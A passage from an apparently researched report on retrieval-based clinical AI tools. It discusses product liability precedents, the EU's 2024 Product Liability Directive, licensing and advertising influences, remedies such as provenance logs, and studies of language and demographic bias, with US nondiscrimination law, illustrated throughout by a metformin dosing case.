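The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where the injuries were worse. Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited them. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. It feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas, and it declined to make an exception for instruction books because they would be too hard to distinguish from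 other books. It also found that a publisher has no duty to investigate a book's accuracy or to warn readers that it has not done so.

These rules protect publishers of honest opinions, but they can also reward a publisher for not checking. Lippincott's position might have been weaker if its staff had reviewed the treatment. *Winter* recognized that a publisher can take on a duty, citing a case against *Good Housekeeping*, which had examined a product and given it a guarantee seal. A developer that grades its sources' quality or promises that it has verified them may likewise take on more responsibility than a bookseller. That risk should not discourage developers from grading sources, so a court should look at what the developer promised and how carefully it kept the promise.

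The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, protected a newspaper publisher on different grounds in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). A column in the newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. Because the advice did not concern the newspaper's own presentation or use, the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The reader could still bring other kinds of claim, such as one based on fault.

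### Why makers of flight charts did not escape

US courts have treated the charts that show pilots how to approach an airport very differently from other published information. Several courts have held that these charts are products, so their makers can be strictly liable. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* describes a plane crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The airline's insurer paid the families' claims and sued Jeppesen, which made such charts.

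The court in *Winter* accepted those rulings but said a chart is like a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, while *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* is more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be like a compass. This passing remark in a case about a book doesn't bind later courts, but patients' lawyers will probably quote it.

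In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), another appeals court rejected Jeppesen's argument that its charts were only a service. The court emphasized that Jeppesen mass-produced the charts, but said that data supplied under individually tailored arrangements might not be a product.

### Is the answer a book, a chart or a service?

A retrieval-based tool has something in common with all three. Consider three parts of one reply to the clinician who asks about metformin:

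| Part of the reply | Closest comparison | What favors it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation of the label's limits | Book | It passes on what somebody else wrote | The developer chose this passage over others |
| "This man's eGFR is 31.2" | Chart or compass | A technical result for immediate use, which every user with the same data would get | The tool followed the old equation correctly |
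| "He can stay on metformin" | Service | Individual advice about one patient | No person gave it, and the same software serves hundreds of thousands of clinicians |

The comparison with a chart is strongest for calculations. In one California case cited in *Winter*, a chart did not show the highest land around a landing site, contrary to its own design standards. A reply that gives 31.2 and leaves out the current equation has a similar defect, especially if the developer promised current methods in its specification.

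The comparison with a book is weakest when the model writes a new sentence. *Jones* and *Winter* protected companies that distributed an outside author's text. When a model changes "may be considered" to "is recommended", no outside author wrote the error. The developer is then closer to an author than to a publisher, and *Jones* left open whether an author could be liable.

If a court treats the advice as a service, the patient can still sue but will normally have to prove fault. This might not be difficult if the error came from an outdated equation, because the patient could show that the change was public, that the developer had no procedure for finding old passages, and that such a procedure would have been cheap. Strict liability matters most for rare errors in well-tested tools, where fault would be much harder to prove even though the patient's injury might be just as bad.

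It would be more sensible to judge liability by the part of the system that caused the harm than to classify the whole system as an individual service or a book. The developer supplies the same software to everyone, but that software performs calculations and gives advice that varies by patient. Deciding a lawsuit this way would require good evidence about which part caused the harm.

### What the new European directive changes

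The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product. It covers both installed and online software, including free services with advertisements. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable, even if it was not at fault, when a defect causes death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

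A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning to "always check the sources" would not be a complete defense. Under Article 13, another party's act or omission, such as a clinician's mistake, does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient when a defect also contributed to the harm. A contract between the hospital and the developer cannot limit the patient's rights. A European version of the license in *Sampson* might therefore determine who ultimately pays, but it would not defeat the patient's claim against the developer.

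Suppose the man with kidney disease lives in the EU and sues. He has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive gives him some help:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the reply that gave 31.2 and his hospital record.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the retrieved passages and the dates of updates. It must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.
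3. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the man shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. If the evidence is still too complex for him to prove his case, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his illness, is likely.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that another illness caused the lactic acidosis.

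The rules on safety requirements could matter a great deal for a tool that lacks the medical device certificate it should have, but the man would still have to connect the rule the developer broke to the harm he suffered. The directive also mentions products without legally required logging, but the AI Act's logging requirement won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so it can't help him yet.

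### Whether the developer can call its answer "information"

According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and liability should not extend to the content of digital files, such as e-books. A developer could argue that the harm came from the 2009 equation, which is information, and that its software only displayed it. This defense should be strongest when the source was wrong from the start and the tool quoted it accurately. It is weaker when the software retrieved a superseded document, and weaker still when it misreported a good one, because the harm then came from the software itself.

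The directive also treats a digital service as part of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. One of its examples is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, and a regular supply of guidelines to a clinical tool looks similar. On this reading, each guideline is still information, but the service that updates the guidelines is part of the tool, and a failure in that service can make the tool defective. No court has decided this question, which could well be the most important one for these products.

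*Krone* doesn't settle the question, because the court was interpreting the previous directive, which applied only to movable goods. The newspaper also just printed the advice, while a clinical tool searches, calculates and composes. But the distinction between a product and the advice it carries may survive, so *Krone* will still be useful to a developer whose tool repeats a publisher's mistake word for word.

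The rules on timing also favor the patient. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from an update, a connected service or the lack of an update necessary for safety, provided these were within its control. A developer that can change its corpus every day would find it hard to claim that an outdated passage was outside its control. It could still point to the preamble, which discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity and says the directive creates no general duty to provide them.

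The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this defense is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. It would fail in the metformin case once the kidney societies had announced their recommendation. A better argument would be that European specialists still accept the 2009 equation, but they accept it without the race term that produced the figure of 31.2.

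### An uneven start

The new directive covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026 (corrected from December 9), according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old directive still covers earlier products, but its application to software is less certain. A clinical tool that was on sale in 2025 would come under the new rules only after a substantial modification. Extending the tool from drug lookups to treatment advice might qualify, but adding documents probably would not.

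Each member state must also write the directive into national law, and many are late. When Reed Smith reviewed progress in the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since scheduled a vote for October 8, as Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules will cover apps and AI from December 9. In Austria, where the horseradish case began, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

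Delay in passing the national law matters because a directive normally binds governments and does not by itself let a patient sue a private company. Until their country passes that law, patients may have to rely on the old rules or prove fault.

The directive leaves claims against a negligent doctor or hospital to national law. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. Centrist parties in the Parliament disagree about reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

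### How licenses can tilt the evidence

A tool can end up relying on weaker evidence without anyone intending it. Developers need licenses to search the full text of many journals, and without a license they may have only an article's abstract. Suppose the index holds 40 passages from a licensed article and one from an unlicensed article of equal quality. If each passage independently has a 0.5% chance of reaching the model, the licensed article has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.995^40) of influencing the answer, compared with 0.5% for the unlicensed one.

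This example is simplified, because passages in one article are not independent and a good ranking step can correct some of the imbalance. But a license can still influence answers even if the developer never tells the software to favor its partners. Licenses are also useful, because the full text may contain an exception that the abstract leaves out. The remedy is to keep licenses, but disclose which publishers' full texts the tool can search and test whether licensed sources displace better ones.

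Ownership raises a similar concern, because a publisher that builds its own tool has a reason to cite its own journals. Those journals may also be the best available, so a hospital could check for bias by asking the tool questions for which the leading guideline comes from a competitor.

### Advertisements beside the answer and inside it

OpenEvidence shows physicians advertisements, many from drug companies, during the roughly five seconds they wait for a reply. The company says ads accompany 5% of physicians' questions, according to the Miami Herald. If that share applied to all 30 million monthly questions and consultations, OpenEvidence would show about 1.5 million ads a month, or around two per user.

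A sponsor could influence care in several ways. It might pay for a clearly labeled ad that has no effect on the tool's reply. Its payment might affect which sources the tool retrieves or how the tool ranks them. It might also have funded research that the tool cites, in which case the reply can favor its product even if the developer was not paid.

The usual safeguard is a developer's promise to keep ads and answers separate. A false promise could support a claim of misrepresentation, and the court in *Winter* noted that a claim of intentional or fraudulent misrepresentation would have been stronger than the claims before it. Outsiders could partly test the promise by asking the same questions with and without ads and comparing the sources and recommendations. They would need to repeat each question many times, because the wording of answers varies anyway, and developers would have to provide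 a version without ads.

Even complete separation of ads from answers would not stop an ad from influencing the clinician. A clinician who asks whether a man should stop metformin might see an ad for a newer diabetes drug just before reading that he should. The answer could be correct and the ad could still bias the clinician's choice of replacement. Developers could reduce this risk by not showing ads for drugs that compete with the one in the question, though those are probably the ads companies would pay most to show.

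Product liability offers patients little help with ordinary advertising. *Winter* cites a case in which a court found the publisher of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a drug reference, not liable for omitting a warning because the work was more like advertising than a reference book. It seems strange that a resemblance to advertising would protect the publisher of a book doctors rely on. A developer that presents its tool's replies as independent evidence should not be able to use the same defense if it has let a sponsor influence them.

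### Which remedies would help

Compensation comes after the injury, so a good remedy should also make the next one less likely. The main proposals work on different faults:

| Remedy | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance log | Shows which fault occurred | Does not prevent the first error |
| Retraction check | Removes withdrawn papers | Misses papers that relied on them, and outdated ones that nobody retracted |
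| Duty to correct | Warns clinicians who received a bad answer | Somebody must first discover the error |
| Indemnity | Makes the party at fault pay the others' costs | Worth little if that party has no money |
| Insurance | Makes sure that money is available | May weaken the incentive to be careful |

A provenance log records how the tool produced an answer. It should contain the question, the retrieved passages with their dates, the ranking, the model version, the reply and any ad shown beside it. An investigator could then tell the four faults apart. If the retrieved passage gives the wrong dose, the source may be at fault. If it contains an outdated equation, the corpus is at fault. If the passage is right but the reply is wrong, the model misreported it. If a better document ranked below the one the tool used, the investigator should ask why it ranked lower.

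*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that generative AI makes it structurally difficult to assign malpractice or product liability when a clinician acts on a plausible error, and examines traceability as part of the solution. Cost is a weak objection to keeping a record of each answer. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, 30 million answers a month would fill 1.5 terabytes, and ten years of records, matching the directive's normal limit on claims, would fill 180 terabytes. Privacy is a stronger objection because questions may contain patient details, so developers should restrict access and store identifying details separately.

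Software can also easily compare the corpus with lists of retracted papers every night and block any matches. Reviews and guidelines that relied on a retracted paper take more work to check, since losing one study may not change a guideline's conclusion. The tool could flag those documents for an expert instead of removing them. There is often no equivalent list of superseded documents, so publishers could help by sending corrections and replacements to every developer that licenses their content.

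A duty to correct would be easier for a service with verified accounts to fulfil than for a textbook publisher, because the service can find everyone who received the outdated equation. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, correcting a month's errors would take up to 3,000 messages, which is manageable. Each message should identify the wrong answer and explain what to check, because a general notice that the corpus has changed would be easy to ignore. Developers may fear that a correction will be used against them. The EU directive partly addresses this by stating that a recall or similar step should count in assessing a defect but should not by itself create a presumption of one.

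An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. It would be fair for the developer to cover hospitals' losses from faults in its corpus, search and display, and for the hospital to cover the developer's losses from outdated local protocols. Model suppliers could accept similar terms for errors they introduce. Reed Smith advises companies to review such clauses and to secure access to the information they would need in court. A doctor with a free individual account usually has nobody to negotiate for them, and standard terms may put most of the risk on the doctor.

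Insurance can fill some of the gap, but clinicians and hospitals should ask whether their policies cover decisions that relied on AI. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product and technology policies for similar coverage. AuntMinnie reports a suggestion that physicians and hospital systems act together to demand coverage suited to AI. Insurers could also improve safety by charging less to developers that keep logs and correct errors promptly, and by suing developers whose errors lead to claims. After the Las Vegas crash, the insurer that had paid the families sued the chart maker. A malpractice insurer that paid the metformin patient could similarly try to recover the money from the developer, and would have more lawyers and better access to experts than the patient did.

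## Equity: do these tools serve all patients, and what does the law require?

Patients can claim compensation only for errors that somebody notices. If a tool gives worse answers about a small group, each clinician may see too few of those patients to recognize a pattern, and the tool's average score will barely change. Equity here means that a tool's quality and benefits are no worse for some patient groups, languages or regions than for others. Retrieval can reduce inequalities, but it can also create new ones.

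### What a better corpus could do, and where it runs out

Yang and colleagues argue that retrieval could help clinical AI serve a wider range of patients. English sources supplied 92.64% of the text used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, so other languages had little influence on what it learned. A developer who can't retrain a model can still add national guidelines, local research and notes on local practice to the corpus it searches. If a guideline exists only on paper, image recognition could make it searchable. For a question about a particular ethnic group, the system could retrieve studies of how common a disease is in that group and how its symptoms differ.

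In the metformin case, a hospital without access to the cystatin C test could add a protocol for borderline patients that doesn't require the test. The tool could then give advice the clinician can follow.

The same article warns that this may not work for the groups that need it most. If there is little good research on a group, the search finds little, and the model relies on its training data, which has the same gaps. Yang and colleagues conclude that minority groups "are unlikely to benefit much from existing RAG systems".

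Retrieval can help when the model never learned the contents of a good existing document, such as a national guideline, but it can't help when nobody has done the research.

### Where quality can fall

A patient can get a worse answer because of any part of the system:

| Part | How it can disadvantage a patient | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | It has little research on the patient's group, or an outdated formula based on race | Researchers, publishers, developer |
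| Language of the question | The search model learned mostly from English and misses relevant passages | Developer |
| Ranking | Passages about the general population crowd out the few about the patient's group | Developer |
| Model | It recommends different care for patients with the same clinical facts | Model supplier, developer |
| Access | The product isn't offered in the country, or the clinic can't afford to run it | Developer, hospital, government |

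The 2009 kidney equation is an example of a corpus fault. A tool that used it would recommend that the Black man stay on metformin and that a white man with the same age and creatinine level stop taking it. This could happen even if the language model had no racial bias, because it would only be applying the formula it received.

The ranking problem depends partly on how the clinician words the question. If a corpus has 200 passages about a drug and two of them concern a reaction that is more common in one ethnic group, the tool may retrieve those two if the question names the group, but probably won't otherwise. Naming the group can also bring up outdated material, as in the kidney example, so it would be poor advice to tell clinicians always to mention race or never to mention it.

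### Questions in other languages

The search itself can fail in a language other than English. In *MMed-Bench-IR*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 340 English biomedical questions into five other languages and searched about 80,000 English passages for the evidence. They scored each search system from 0 to 1 on how well it placed relevant passages among its top ten results.

SapBERT, a search model specialized in English biomedical terms, scored 0.818 in English and 0.056 in Japanese. A clinician's search in Japanese would have returned almost nothing useful, leaving the language model to answer from its training. A multilingual search model with a reranking step scored 0.895 in English, 0.772 in Japanese and 0.715 in Chinese. Using it instead of SapBERT reduced the gap between the best and worst language from 0.76 to 0.18.

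Some of the remaining gap may come from the translations. In a check by another AI model, only about 80% of the Japanese questions and 78% of the Chinese ones kept their clinical meaning. The comparison between search systems is still fair because they all received the same questions. It suggests that a developer who tests only in English could miss a nearly total failure in another language.

Better search should matter only if it leads to better answers, and Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, measured this. They gave nine language models 125 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, in six languages. Native speakers had checked the translations into Basque and Kazakh. The average percentages of correct answers for five of the languages were:

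| Language | No retrieval | English medical collections | English web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Spanish | 69.4 | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| French | 69.9 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| Basque | 55.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| Kazakh | 54.4 | 62.5 | 66.9 |

Retrieval helped most in the languages where the models were weakest. With English web search, the gap in scores between English and Basque fell from 17 points to about 8. It narrowed further when the models were given half their documents in English and half in the language of the question. This is the best evidence that retrieval can narrow gaps between languages, but it comes from exam questions and models that are no longer current. With only 125 questions, each model's score is also uncertain by about eight points either way.

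The results also show how little source material there is outside English. PubMed supplied 18.8% of what the web search found in English and less than 0.03% in the other languages. Restricting a tool to well-known medical sources is usually a sensible precaution, but a developer who does so may leave the tool with hardly any material in Basque.

Yeginbergen and colleagues report that retrieval lowered the accuracy of the two largest models by 2.4% on average, mainly in widely used languages, but that web search still improved both models' results in Basque. Retrieval may therefore remain useful for neglected languages after it stops helping stronger models answer exam questions in English.

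Stronger models don't automatically close the language gap, though. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models in nine languages. The best publicly downloadable model, Qwen3-32B-thinking, was 21.7 points less accurate on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more written material. Most of that gap came from Swahili and Zulu, while accuracy in Thai was about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. Specialized medical models were not reliably more consistent across languages.

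### Clinics with little money or equipment

Downloadable models matter for equity because a clinic can run them without paying for each question or sending patient data abroad. Sun, Genovese and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Modeling of Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, examined whether small downloadable models are good enough for plastic surgery. They tested 120 configurations on 40 questions, combining two free models with different search models and ways of splitting and storing the documents.

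The best configuration scored 0.786 out of 1 for similarity to answers that physicians had checked (95% confidence interval 0.682 to 0.889). Using a search model designed for clinical notes instead of an ordinary one lowered the score by about 0.17, so a clinic that chose it for its medical focus would have had worse results.

This is encouraging about cost but provides little evidence about equity. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning to the right ones, not whether they were accurate, and a very similar answer can still contain the wrong dose. They ran the experiment on a powerful data-center chip and recommend testing the models on ordinary computers. The questions were in English and came with answers from a standard textbook. One was about how many people die of burns each year in the United States, which is of little use to a clinic in Malawi.

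The findings from *HealMed* suggest that the models a poor clinic can most easily run itself may lose the most accuracy in its patients' languages. A shared national service that runs a stronger model and maintains the local guidelines might serve such a clinic better.

Research on these questions is scarce. Only seven of the 251 studies in the review by Yang, Wong and colleagues explicitly examined bias, and only six dealt with low-resource settings. Most of the search models in the review were trained mainly on English text. The review also excluded papers in other languages, so it may have missed relevant work.

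### Bias in models without retrieval

The largest study of bias in medical advice tested language models on their own. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's background but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments for some subgroups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other patients, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported such differences.

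Tests of newer models have found smaller effects. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their assessments of dental X-rays when the researchers added a race or sex label, but never by more than about 6% of one step on the rating scale. The task was different, so the smaller effects don't prove that models have become fairer. The three models also disagreed about the main diagnosis almost as much as if they had been guessing. A patient's care could therefore depend more on which model the clinic uses than on the patient's race, which is also a kind of inequality.

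*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups when the models received simple instructions, but none when they were asked to reason step by step.

None of these studies shows how a retrieval-based tool would behave. Its model may have the same tendencies, but the retrieved documents could correct them or add others.

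### Does retrieval reduce bias?

The cleanest before-and-after comparison comes from outside medicine. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) measured how strongly a small Llama model favored stereotypes before and after giving it related passages from Wikipedia or the wider web. Bias fell in nine of ten categories, including race and gender, but the score for socioeconomic status rose from 2.07 to about 2.5. That increase is worrying for medicine because income was one of the characteristics that changed the recommendations in the Mount Sinai study.

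When Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step with the retrieved passages, overall bias was higher than without retrieval. Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect in the radiology study, so a developer can't assume it makes a tool fairer.

Other experiments suggest that the search itself can introduce bias. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which tested small models, adding an irrelevant demographic detail to a question caused a fairness failure in the search 28.5% of the time. Race had the strongest effect, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. Such a failure could lead a tool to the race-based kidney equation.

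In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked the same medical questions about patients of different races and genders and compared the documents that the search returned. Depending on the model and the test, 61% to 76% of the documents were the same. Some differences may be appropriate, because the search should return different sources for a pregnant woman than for a man.

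They also measured how far the accuracy of the answers differed between groups:

disparity = highest accuracy in any group − lowest accuracy in any group

For one model on one set of exam questions, the disparity was 13 percentage points. It fell to 7 points when the researchers asked each question in several demographic versions and used the most common answer. But accuracy was only 18.7% before this change and 22.9% after it, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the result is weak evidence about any product that clinicians would use.

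Voting also removes medically important differences between patients. Kidney function equations use the patient's sex for good reason, so a vote across male and female versions of a question could give a woman the answer for a man.

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested a stronger model, DeepSeek V3, on ten emergency cases. They changed only the patient's race and checked where the model ranked the diagnoses that experts considered most important. With retrieval, the average difference between racial groups fell from about 0.26 to 0.16 places in the list. The differences were already tiny without retrieval, and not every measure improved. The tool searched a collection of case descriptions with experts' lists of diagnoses, much like the test's answer key, so a search of ordinary medical literature would probably have helped less.

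Retrieval's effect on bias depends on the documents, the search and the instructions, so somebody has to test each product. Together, the experiments do not support the claim that retrieval removes bias or that it generally makes bias worse.

### Why small groups defeat testing

Testing each product for each group is hard because small samples give imprecise error rates. Suppose a tool makes errors in 5% of all cases, and a hospital finds five errors in 50 cases from one minority group. That is 10%, twice the overall rate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so the group's true error rate could be the same as the overall rate or four times as high.

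A tester would need about 430 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%, based on the formula researchers use to size trials.

Testing every combination of four racial groups, two sexes and three languages, 24 in all, would require more than 10,000 cases. At ten minutes per answer, grading them would take about 1,700 hours. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a tool treated everyone equally and researchers made 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be 64%.

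Testers can detect a gap with far fewer cases if they ask matched questions. A tester could ask 200 questions twice, changing only the patient's race. Suppose ten answers are right only for the white patient and one is right only for the Black patient. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Detecting the same gap of 4.5 percentage points with separate cases would take many hundreds of them.

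However, matched questions show only whether the label changes the answer. They don't show whether the tool has enough information about diseases that mostly affect one group, because a question about sickle cell disease, for example, has no natural counterpart. Developers and hospitals would have to pool their cases to test those subjects, since a single hospital, which may struggle to staff even basic tests, could not collect enough.

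### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal funding. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule under this law on "patient care decision support tools" (section 92.210). It prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools.

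The duty falls on "covered entities", such as hospitals. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the definition of a tool includes both software and non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts. A retrieval-based tool that supports decisions about patients should therefore qualify, whether or not FDA considers it a medical device. The rule also still applies if a hospital replaces the software with a paper chart that uses the 2009 equation.

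Covered entities must make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. They had to comply by May 1, 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that a reorganization of HHS and the removal of several online compliance resources had made future enforcement less clear.

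In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court has since struck down parts of the 2024 Section 1557 regulations that extended protection to gender identity. HHS (2026) announced on June 1 that the "core protections" remained in effect. The duty concerning decision tools, in section 92.210, appears to be still in force, because that section is not among the vacated provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026).

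The other development may matter more for these tools. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes how HHS stopped using disparate impact in 2026 to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Section 1557 has its own regulations but builds on Title VI, and the effect of the change on section 92.210 is unsettled.

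The law could treat two faults differently even though they harm patients in the same way. The 2009 equation treats Black patients differently by design, so a complaint about it would not need to rely on disparate impact. Another tool might apply the same method to everyone but work badly for one group because the literature on that group is thin. That is a typical case of disparate impact, and it would be much harder to challenge if HHS applied the same approach to Section 1557. Thin literature is probably the more common problem for retrieval-based tools.

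### What compliance would involve

A hospital that used a retrieval-based tool for drug questions could make a reasonable effort as follows:

1. List the tools its clinicians use, including free ones on personal accounts.
2. Ask the developer which patient groups and languages it has tested, and with how many cases.
3. Search the tool's answers for formulas that use race, starting with kidney function.
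4. Ask 50 to 100 matched questions that differ only in race, sex, age or disability, and have a clinician decide whether each difference in the answers has a medical reason.
5. Act on what it finds. It might add a protocol that names the current kidney equation, get the developer to remove the old one, or tell staff not to use the tool for kidney dosing in the meantime.
6. Keep the results and repeat the questions after major updates.

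These steps would catch the fault in the metformin case within an afternoon. They wouldn't show that the tool works equally well for everyone, but "reasonable efforts" probably doesn't require that.

The law gives the hospital this duty but little power to fulfill it. Developers aren't normally covered entities, so Section 1557 doesn't require them to test their tools on different groups of patients or publish the results. The disclosure rule that ONC is abolishing gave hospitals some of this information. ONC cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason to drop the disclosure rule, although hospitals need such information to comply with the nondiscrimination rule. A hospital can ask for the information in its contract with the developer, but a doctor in a small practice that takes Medicaid may have similar legal duties and no contract to negotiate.

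The same rule has a separate section on meaningful access for patients with limited English. It is relevant when a clinician has the tool write instructions in the patient's language. A bad translation of a correct answer could harm a Spanish-speaking patient, so the hospital should test the tool's translations separately.

The EU AI Act's duty to examine data for bias, which has been postponed, may not cover a tool's corpus. Yang, Wong and colleagues call for regulation and ethical guidelines to develop alongside the technology, and for more work on languages, cultures and poor regions before it is used worldwide.

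### Equal accuracy or equal outcomes

People who agree that tools should be fair can still disagree about what to equalize. Suppose that, without a tool, clinicians make errors for 30% of patients in a large group and 40% in a small one. With the tool, the rates are 15% and 30%. Both groups do better, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 15. A rule that strictly required equal accuracy would forbid this tool but allow one with an error rate of 29% in both groups. Compared with the first tool, the second would lower the small group's error rate by one point and raise the large group's by 14.

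Equal accuracy may also fail to produce equal health. If 10% of one group and 20% of another have poor kidney function, and the tool gives dangerous dosing advice to 5% of patients with poor kidney function, it will endanger five people in every 1,000 in the first group and ten in the second. A developer concerned with outcomes would put more effort into kidney questions than the number of errors alone would justify.

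Even experts can find it difficult to decide whether an equation for estimating kidney function should include race. The current equation leaves race out, but it slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people, which can lead to earlier specialist care or prevent a patient from getting a useful drug.

Outcomes are the better goal, but they take years to measure and depend on many things besides the tool. A minimum standard makes more sense for deciding whether to use a tool now. No group should do worse with the tool than without it, dangerous errors should stay below a fixed limit in every group, and any remaining gap between groups should be public so that the developer has a reason to reduce it.

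### Mandatory reporting or voluntary disclosure

The argument for requiring developers to report results by group is that few do so by choice. The small number of studies on bias suggests that researchers don't often report such results voluntarily either. Under a voluntary system, developers with poor results could withhold them, as they can with voluntary benchmarks.

Critics can point out that results for small groups are often too uncertain to mean anything, that reporting very small numbers could make patients identifiable, and that large companies could more easily afford the cost. A developer could also test 50 patients, find "no significant difference" and advertise its tool as fair, even though such a small test could easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

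These are good reasons to be careful about what the law requires, but it could still usefully require developers to report which groups and languages they tested, how many cases they used, and the confidence interval for each result. Stating that a tool was not tested in Swahili takes no extra work and would help a Kenyan clinic more than an average score. Matched questions don't involve real patients, so they raise few privacy concerns, and a shared benchmark could include them. The group comparisons that FDA is considering would not apply to exempt tools.

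### Whether waiting harms the people it should protect

If regulators or developers hold a tool back until it performs equally well in every language, the people with the fewest alternatives may wait longest. A clinical officer in a rural clinic may have nobody to ask about a borderline kidney result, whereas a specialist in Boston can ask a colleague. For that officer, a tool that is worse in Swahili than in English could still be better than no help.

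But those people may be the least protected when the tool is wrong. They are less likely to have a second clinician who would catch the error, a hospital that monitors the product or a lawyer who could sue the developer. The benefit of moving quickly is also uncertain. The Kenyan trial, for example, did not establish that the assistant reduced treatment failure.

These tools should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise receive, which differs by place and task. A clinic with no specialist could reasonably start using a tool to look up national guidelines in a language that the developer has tested, as long as a clear notice lists the untested languages. The clinic should not use the tool for dosing advice until local clinicians have tried it on their own common cases. A health service that can't supply every clinic at once could choose the first clinics at random, so that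 it can learn whether patients benefit.
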